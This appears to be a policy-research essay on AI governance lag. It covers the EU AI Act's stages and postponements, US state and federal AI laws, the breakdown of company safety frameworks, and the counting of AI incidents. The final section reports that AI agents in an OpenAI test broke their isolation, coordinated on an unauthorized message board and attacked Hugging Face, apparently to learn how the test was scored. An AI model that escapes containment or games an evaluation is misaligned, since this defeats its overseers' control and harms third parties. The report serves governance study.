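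Legislators could avoid such delays by acting early, but David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is hard. As *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his dilemma, governments can still change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and it is hard to change. Collingridge's example was a British Royal Commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Because forecasts are so poor, he recommended choices that are easy to reverse.

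The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm. The report also lists slow governance cycles as an obstacle, since AI systems can change several times while a government drafts and passes one law.

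In 2011 Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert edited a book on the "pacing problem". Its title refers to a "growing gap" between new technologies and their oversight, which is a stronger claim than Ogburn's. The gap might instead be wide but stable, or even shrinking, and finding out requires a consistent way of measuring response times.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the delay in governing robots and other AI-controlled machines into three lags, which also apply to software. Observational lag is the time officials take to get reliable information about where firms use the technology and with what effects. Institutional lag, which Liu defines more narrowly than above, is the time between a verified warning sign and a substantive response. Such a response changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or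 delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. Distributive lag is the time between measurable harm to wages, hours or regional employment and the arrival of help for the people affected. Liu adds that a government that detects few problems may lag badly even if it responds quickly to those it does detect.

### The EU's AI Act, stage by stage

Before a law has its full effect, officials must notice a problem, propose a rule, enact it, bring it into force and enforce it. The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented example for AI. There is no clear date when officials first noticed the problem, but the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published a discussion paper on regulating AI in February 2020, fourteen months before it proposed the Act. The table shows the later stages.

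| Stage | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Member states give final approval | 21 May 2024 | 37 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Bans on practices such as social scoring apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
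| Duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| Duties apply to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

Enacting the EU AI Act took 37 months, less than half of the total wait for its first duties on high-risk AI. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and from August 2027 for products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date by sixteen months and the second by twelve. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Member states were due to name their authorities by August 2025, but Germany, for example, missed that deadline and later chose its Federal Network Agency as the central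 authority, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The EU took eight months to postpone part of the Act, compared with 39 months to bring the Act into force.

The delay also reduces what the rules will cover. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. Companies selling hiring or credit software therefore have sixteen more months to launch systems that may stay outside the rules for years.

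### From months to doublings

The 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, so the lag in regulating them is better measured from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The Commission's power to fine providers of these models began 44 months later. At METR's long-run estimate of one doubling every seven months, AI systems' time horizon would have doubled about 6.3 times in that period, growing about 80-fold. At the more recent estimates of one doubling every four months, it would have doubled 11 times, growing about 2,000-fold.

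This calculation is only an illustration, because neither doubling time fits the whole period. METR's figures imply at least 8 doublings in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview. The end point is also debatable, because providers had binding duties after 32 months, a year before anyone could fine them for a breach. Counting to the earlier date gives 5 to 8 doublings.

Nobody knows how much a doubling matters to a given rule. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense for a strong model as for a weak one, but a rule that lists specific dangerous abilities may be out of date after one release. The number of doublings shows how much models had changed by the time the Commission could act, but a law that took effect after eight doublings isn't necessarily eight times as obsolete as one that took effect after one.

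### State laws in America

In the United States, states have passed most of the binding AI rules. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, 37 months after ChatGPT's release. By then the EU's first duties for general-purpose models applied, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares SB 53 with two laws that take effect in January 2027. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits.

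New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework and send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. When an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. The 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when the company establishes that an incident has happened or has good reason to believe one has, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The deadline therefore doesn't limit how long a company takes to discover an incident.

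New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company under the full duties, $3 million is about 0.6 per cent of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine companies up to 3 per cent. New York has at least prepared to enforce its law on time. In November, it opened a registration portal and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

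Many bills never become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Utah's bill on frontier models passed a House committee without dissent in 2026 but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

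Some federal proposals would stop states from legislating on AI at all. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but a draft House bill later proposed a three-year ban. Its supporters want companies to have one national standard instead of fifty. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Such a ban could prevent states from responding to new problems while Congress was still deciding what to do.

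### Brussels and Washington, October to December 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, weeks before the Commission gained its new powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at that point (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents in October and sent more questions on 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. By Liu's definitions, both the regulator and the companies had an observational lag.

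On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information. If such requests are merely preliminary, the response time, measured from July, is still increasing and would reach about six months if proceedings opened in January. The case may then depend on whether the Act applies, since it has exemptions for research and the agents escaped during internal tests. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether it does.

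The EU was still setting up other parts of its system. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's Advisory Forum adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November, more than two years after the Act entered into force. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what the companies themselves declare.

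In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In October, President Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents. The FTC could act without waiting for an AI law because it was investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law.

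Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI. From January 2027 they will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Passing new laws will be harder because they lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto (Jones Walker (2026), in *AI After The Midterms*). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from adding their own duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author now wants stricter state laws to survive. Her Republican partner had not agreed to her changes by the end of November, so the bill could lose Republican support (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

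### Long stillness, then a burst

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained how a policy can barely change for decades and then change greatly within a few years, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they leave most of them to small groups of officials, companies and specialists, who make minor adjustments. An accident or a campaign can change how the public sees a subject, and then other politicians, courts and agencies take it up and attract more attention to it. In the 1950s, for example, a small circle of supporters ran American policy on civil nuclear power. By the 1970s, opponents had taken the issue to courts, state agencies and unfriendly congressional committees.

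Suppose a technology makes a law one unit more out of date every year. A legislature that revises the law annually makes ten changes of one unit in a decade. Another waits until the gap reaches ten units, so it changes nothing for nine years and then makes one change of ten. Statisticians use kurtosis to measure this pattern of little change in most years and a very large change in a few. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and 8.1 for the second legislature.

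Jones and Baumgartner found the same shape, a high peak with fat tails, in decades of annual changes to the American federal budget. Jones and other colleagues also found fatter tails in budgets than in election results or news coverage. They attributed this to friction, meaning that more people can block or delay a budget change. A long delay can therefore end in an abrupt change.

Phil Aroneanu, who campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, expects this to happen in Congress. He told AP that once the position against regulation breaks, "it's going to break dramatically" (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The theory makes that plausible but can't predict when it will happen, and some expected bursts never come. Congress, for example, has debated a general privacy law for more than two decades without passing one.

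In 2026, the EU postponed its first duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027, which moved them from the baseline period to the test period. Rules for AI in hiring, credit, insurance, education, policing and border control will all begin on the same day. A simple count of new duties will therefore be higher in 2027–2031 partly because of the postponement. Companies have known the date since July, so the change will be large but expected. Researchers should count scheduled and unscheduled changes separately.

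Five annual figures per period are far too few to estimate kurtosis. Using all fifty American states would give 250 figures per period. But mixing legislatures that often legislate on AI, like California's, with ones that rarely do would itself produce fat tails, so researchers would first need to divide each state's changes by their usual size in that state.

### When delay is useful

Liu calls governance lag a risk multiplier because it determines whether anyone detects and limits other harms in time. That is often right, but the EU's AI Act is a partial counterexample. The 2021 draft classified AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, which works poorly for chatbots because they have many uses. If the EU had passed that draft within a year, the law would have had no rules for some of the decade's most important AI products. The slow negotiations gave member states and the European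 Parliament time to add some.

Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed rules can freeze early assumptions into law. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, written for heavy steam engines, limited road vehicles to 4 miles an hour and required a person to walk in front with a red flag. Parliament didn't exempt light motor cars from such rules until 1896.

Colorado's broad AI Act of 2024 may be a modern case of hasty law. Legislators delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect and before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It is hard to tell from outside whether the first law was badly designed or the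 companies simply won. Carvão and colleagues recall the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often serves the firms it covers because they have more at stake in it than ordinary voters do.

Officials can also act quickly. In January 2024, a robocall used an imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting in a primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission announced that a 1991 law against artificial voices in unwanted calls covered AI-generated voices. Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to block ChatGPT in the country four months after its release. Access returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes.

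New legislation took longer, even when nearly everyone wanted it. Around the turn of 2026, users of the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualized images of real people without their consent. EU legislators added a ban on AI systems that make such images to the Omnibus. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal, which is very quick for an EU law. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta about "nudification" apps on the same day.

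Delay seems most defensible when legislators learn from it and people can undo any harm done in the meantime. Legislators did learn from the negotiations over general-purpose models. The sixteen-month postponement is harder to defend on those grounds, because the EU needed it mostly to finish standards and set up authorities it had planned years earlier.

### Signs of a longer or shorter lag

The most useful indicator would be the share of serious AI incidents that receive a substantive response, in Liu's sense, within twelve months. An average delay would mislead because it leaves out incidents that nobody has responded to. If officials respond to four incidents out of ten, after 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, the average delay is 7.5 months, even though six incidents got no response. Researchers would have to fix the rule for choosing incidents before 2027 and follow each one for a full year, so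 the baseline figure would not be complete until the end of 2027. With 50 incidents in each period, chance would seldom change the share by more than 20 percentage points, so a larger fall would show that lag was growing, and a larger rise would show that it was shrinking.

That indicator starts only once an incident is known, so the time taken to notice incidents should be measured separately. Regulators could publish how many incidents they first heard about from the developer, how many from journalists or victims, and how many days passed between each incident and the report. New York's 72-hour rule should shorten that interval. If it doesn't, the most likely reason is that companies are slow to discover what their agents have done.

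Postponements are easy to track by comparing the date a duty was first due with the date it applied. The AI Act's high-risk duties have been postponed so far, some by sixteen months and others by twelve. The Omnibus sets fixed dates that don't depend on whether the standards are ready, so another postponement would require another law and would be strong evidence of growing lag. Duties that begin on time without a functioning authority to enforce them would be nearly as bad, but comparing dates wouldn't reveal this.

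The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, provides a benchmark for enforcement. It applied from May 2018, and the French regulator fined Google €50 million under it eight months later. A first fine for a provider of general-purpose models by April 2027 would match that pace, counting from the start of the Commission's powers in August 2026. But the GDPR case began with complaints that campaigners had ready when the law took effect, while the Commission has to establish what happened inside two companies' test environments. A fine in 2028 would therefore be slow but not alarming. If incidents continued and there was no formal decision of any kind by 2029, that would suggest the powers had not produced a working response.

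## When existing rules and safety commitments stop working

A rule that arrives on time can still stop working later. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 29-month-old promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. The promise was part of a framework, meaning a standing set of rules, tests or commitments that people rely on, such as a statute, a technical standard or a company safety policy. Counting how often frameworks fail is another way to compare 2022–2026 with 2027–2031.

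### What counts as a breakdown

A framework can break down in four ways. Those who wrote it may suspend it, or they may abandon it or its main promise. The technology it should limit may outgrow it, for example by causing harm at a stage the rules don't cover. Or it may stop measuring what it was meant to measure, like an exam every candidate now passes.

Many AI safety policies consist of if-then rules that require a developer to add a safeguard once a model can do something dangerous. If a model crosses that threshold and the developer adds the safeguard, the policy has worked.

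A planned revision changes details but keeps the main promise. OpenAI (2025) announced in February of that year that it was revising its safety policy, and it published the new version in April. Advance notice alone doesn't make a change a planned revision, because a company can also give notice that it will abandon a promise. It helps to ask whether someone who relied on the old version has lost anything. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company removed a goal on testing its own safeguards because it had met the goal almost three months early, so nobody who relied on that goal lost anything.

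A footnote that Anthropic changed on 14 May 2025 is harder to classify. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required stronger protection against theft for its more dangerous models. The old footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from this requirement. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic described as a minor revision. Anthropic put the stronger protections into effect that same month, so it narrowed the requirement just before having to meet it. Under a strict reading, this was a revision because the main promise survived. It would count as a breakdown under a broad reading, because anyone worried about a dishonest employee lost protection just as the requirement took effect. Researchers should record both readings.

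### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. In 2023 it said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer).

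Version 3.0 dropped that requirement on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer commits to the industry-wide measures on its own. Instead, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet.

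Anthropic (2026) defended the change partly by admitting that it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed the policy's thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish.

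The company also argued that no developer could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, though it says this situation has not yet arisen.

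These are serious reasons not to make such a promise, but most of them applied in 2023. Anthropic says it foresaw that a single company might not be able to provide later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be coordinating by then. Its pledge therefore depended on a forecast about governments that turned out to be wrong. The critic thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but would rather it do so openly than silently break them later.

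In the first outside review of Anthropic's new Risk Reports, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from research automated by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but judged the company's evidence inadequate and found that it had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Outside review can therefore expose weak arguments, but Anthropic still decides whether to go ahead.

Anthropic's safety policy may already be facing a harder test. Version 3.4 sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress that researchers can plausibly attribute largely to AI doing research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, thezvi reports. In an updated stock-market filing, Anthropic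 said only that it might soon reach the threshold and had not found that any current model exceeded it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The policy pairs the threshold with promises to log and analyse all critical AI development, attempt ambitious security projects and publish the results for outside review. The framework will have worked if Anthropic does these things when it reaches the threshold.

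In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that AI could speed up model development faster than the company can develop and test safeguards, and that it might not notice the acceleration in time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027.

### OpenAI's rewrite after the summer of 2026

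OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The second version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It requires OpenAI to secure a model with "High" capability before deploying it, and to have safeguards for a "Critical" model while it is still in development (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*).

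Critics thought the 2025 revision weakened OpenAI's safety policy. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had made testing for the ability to spread disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, under conditions that included acknowledging the change publicly and checking that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

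In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting its whole Preparedness Framework. Its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent of compute, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had largely set in 2023, and denied that the break-in at Hugging Face was the only reason for the rewrite (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

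This case would count as a breakdown of the old framework under a broad definition but not a strict one. The pause on Astra shows that the framework could still make OpenAI stop work. However, the break-in happened during an internal test before deployment, when the framework required fewer safeguards for models below Critical. If the models involved were below that level, as they probably were, the technology had outpaced the framework. Yet OpenAI wrote the framework to prevent severe harm on a much larger scale than one company's break-in.

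OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, shows how safety commitments are likely to be rewritten. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, are still an aspiration for OpenAI, which was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

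### Thresholds based on training compute

Governments use training compute to identify the most capable models before anyone has tested them, because developers know roughly how much a training run will need. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ calculations. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties.

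President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued, saying it held back innovation. No federal threshold replaced the one in the order, although California and New York later chose the same figure. The threshold was clearly abandoned for reasons unrelated to whether compute was a good measure.

The EU's threshold remains in the Act, but a model of the kind it should catch has already fallen below it. R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. The underlying model used 37 billion of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on each fragment of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments. By the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per fragment, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. Turning the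 model into R1 added comparatively few calculations.

Better algorithms further weaken the 10²⁵ compute threshold by letting models below it match the capabilities of models above it. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third of its previous level each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations to train today would take only about 1.2 × 10²³ in four years. Meanwhile, frontier developers are using more compute, so the threshold also covers models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by mid-2025, compared with one, GPT-4, in early 2023.

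Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that a compute threshold should only be a first filter, which regulators use to decide which models to examine more closely. The AI Act allows this because the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it. On the strict reading, the rule failed when the threshold missed R1, but on the broad reading, the framework fails only if the Commission doesn't act on such models.

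OpenAI has proposed limits that combine perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, with other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Measuring training compute also misses most of these gains when they come from letting a model work longer on each answer.

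### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

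In November OpenAI named four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked their work to the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the evaluators' access to unreleased models, source code and training data, as each evaluation requires. But three months is too short to judge whether the accord works, and no signatory has had to defend abandoning it.

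It is hard to judge whether a voluntary agreement still holds, because a signatory can stop complying without telling anyone. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with that commitment, yet Anthropic never formally withdrew from it. Researchers could decide now to count the accord as broken down if any signatory has no working external auditor on 29 September 2027.

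### Encryption standards

Encryption protects data with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large quantum computer could solve some of the problems behind older methods, so in August 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published "post-quantum" standards designed to resist attacks from such a computer. Under the schedule Mondaq describes, federal systems could keep using vulnerable algorithms until 2035.

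In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to move high-value assets to the new methods by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). The order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to report every year on progress in national security systems. Those reports could show whether the faster schedule holds.

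On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity bodies confirmed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They didn't say which, and they saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. But they called for faster upgrades because AI is advancing quickly and criminals and hostile states will eventually have similar capabilities. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes a separate release in which the NSA called the discoveries and possible advances in quantum computing a "significant threat". The NSA noted that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, so breaking the encryption in 2030 could expose messages from 2026.

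On 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that experts said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard as people use it today. The NSA still tells agencies to adopt its approved post-quantum list. In a March presentation on that list, Stern (2026) expected no major revisions during the transition.

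Past attacks are a poor guide to how long such a standard will last. Researchers found a theoretical weakness in the widely used SHA-1 algorithm in 2005, but nobody demonstrated a practical attack until 2017. NIST chose SIKE, a candidate for a post-quantum standard, for further study in July 2022, and within weeks two researchers broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

On the public evidence, neither the old standards nor the new ones have broken down. The government has shortened the schedule for a planned replacement, and the old methods still protect most data. A standard would have broken down if an agency withdrew an approved algorithm ahead of schedule because of an attack, or if someone demonstrated a practical attack on the standard as people use it.

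### Counting breakdowns

A framework that exists for a full year contributes one framework-year, and one that begins in July contributes half a year. The yearly rate is

rate = breakdowns / framework-years.

Five breakdowns in 40 framework-years is a rate of 0.125 per framework per year. If the rate is constant, the share of frameworks still intact after t years is e^(−0.125t), so half will have broken down after ln 2 / 0.125, or about 5.5 years.

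The table applies this to the cases above through the end of 2026, assuming no further breakdowns in December. When authors replace a broken framework, the count continues with the replacement.

| Framework | Framework-years | Breakdowns, strict reading | Breakdowns, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety policy | 3.3 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI's safety policy | 3.0 | 0 | 1 |
| US federal compute threshold | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
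| EU compute threshold | 2.4 | 0 | 1 |
| White House accord | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Older encryption standards | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-quantum standards | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17.6 | 2 | 5 |

The strict reading gives a rate of 0.11 a year and a median life of about 6 years, while the broad reading gives 0.28 a year and about 2.5 years. Researchers would have to use the same reading for both periods, and preferably have two people score each case independently.

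Small counts are also weak evidence. Suppose each period had 40 framework-years and the baseline had 5 breakdowns. The test period would need at least 13 breakdowns for an increase that large to have less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring at an unchanged rate. With five times as many framework-years in each period and 25 baseline breakdowns, about 40 breakdowns in the test period would be enough.

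### Why the list must come first

The seven frameworks in the table are a poor sample because most of them attracted attention by changing. Including ten little-noticed technical standards that lasted throughout 2022–2026 would add 50 framework-years and no breakdowns. The strict rate would fall from 0.11 to 0.03, and the median life would rise from 6 years to 23. Anyone who chose the list in 2031 could get almost any result, and could skew it unintentionally because people remember the frameworks that failed.

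Researchers therefore need to fix the list before 2027 and set a rule for admitting new frameworks. They could include the safety policy of every company whose best model is within ten ECI points of the record on 1 January each year. Without such a rule, the test period would contain only older frameworks, which may be less likely to fail because the weakest have already gone. The rule should also treat all versions of a policy as one framework. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, after four in the previous two and a half years, and counting each separately would increase the number of frameworks but not the number of framework-years.

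Even with a fixed list, companies can still promise less. Anthropic can miss a roadmap goal without breaking a hard commitment, so its new policy is less likely to break down than the old one, whether or not its models are safer. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a similar complaint from Nathan Calvin, one of the company's critics, that the separate document Anthropic wrote to satisfy new laws contains no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Researchers should therefore also count the binding promises in each framework at the start and end of each period. A lower breakdown rate would be reassuring only if that number had not also fallen.

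## Counting AI incidents, cyberattacks and outages

A company can keep every promise in its safety policy and still cause accidents, so harm should be counted separately. Most public counts rose during 2022–2026, partly because more people were looking for incidents. But Britain's count of serious cyberattacks fell by more than half in the year to August 2026, just before AI-assisted attacks increased.

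### What the registers contain

The AI Incident Database covers harms and near harms that AI systems have caused. Anyone can submit a case, and editors group reports of the same event under one number. The cases come from the media, as Booth (2026) notes in TIME, so accidents that no journalist hears about rarely appear.

The database had 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4 per cent more than for 2023, and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index report, as relayed by the security blog RockCyber. The 2023 total was therefore 149. Booth puts growth at 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, which implies about 100 incidents in 2022. There is no full total for 2026 yet, but judging by the numbering of its records, editors added 466 incidents between August 2025 and July 2026, some of which happened earlier. Editors keep adding incidents to past years, so earlier totals can also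 change, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

If the yearly totals merely kept growing by half, the database would have 7.6 times as many incidents for 2027–2031 as for 2022–2026 (1.5⁵).

Daniel Atherton, who writes the database's regular roundups, warns against using it to measure how often harm occurs. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. At least 47 of them date from before 2026, including one from 2020. Fifteen come from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of faked media around an election there and searched back through the local press.

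The incidents also differ greatly in severity, but each adds one to the total. In one, a name-reading system reportedly skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona. In another, an AI targeting system was reportedly involved in a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school.

About half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's records. The share of incidents that people caused on purpose has risen every year since 2021, while the share due to weak or unreliable systems has fallen. Much of the growth in incidents therefore seems to come from people misusing systems that work.

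The OECD (2025) runs a monitor that draws on news articles. By September 2026 it had listed about 17,000 events, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. It also counts hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet, such as the funding of AI-enabled weapons. Another entry describes a study in which AI agents developed their own shorthand in a simulation. AI software writes the reasons for each label.

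The OECD notes that AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using that share helps correct for growing interest in AI, but a surge in business stories about AI would also lower it, even if accidents were just as common.

### Agents that escaped from tests

Registers that rely on the press are particularly likely to miss accidents inside AI companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Even OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

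An independent investigation that METR published on 26 August found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for this test, so Daily Maverick (2026) rightly advises caution in extrapolating from it.

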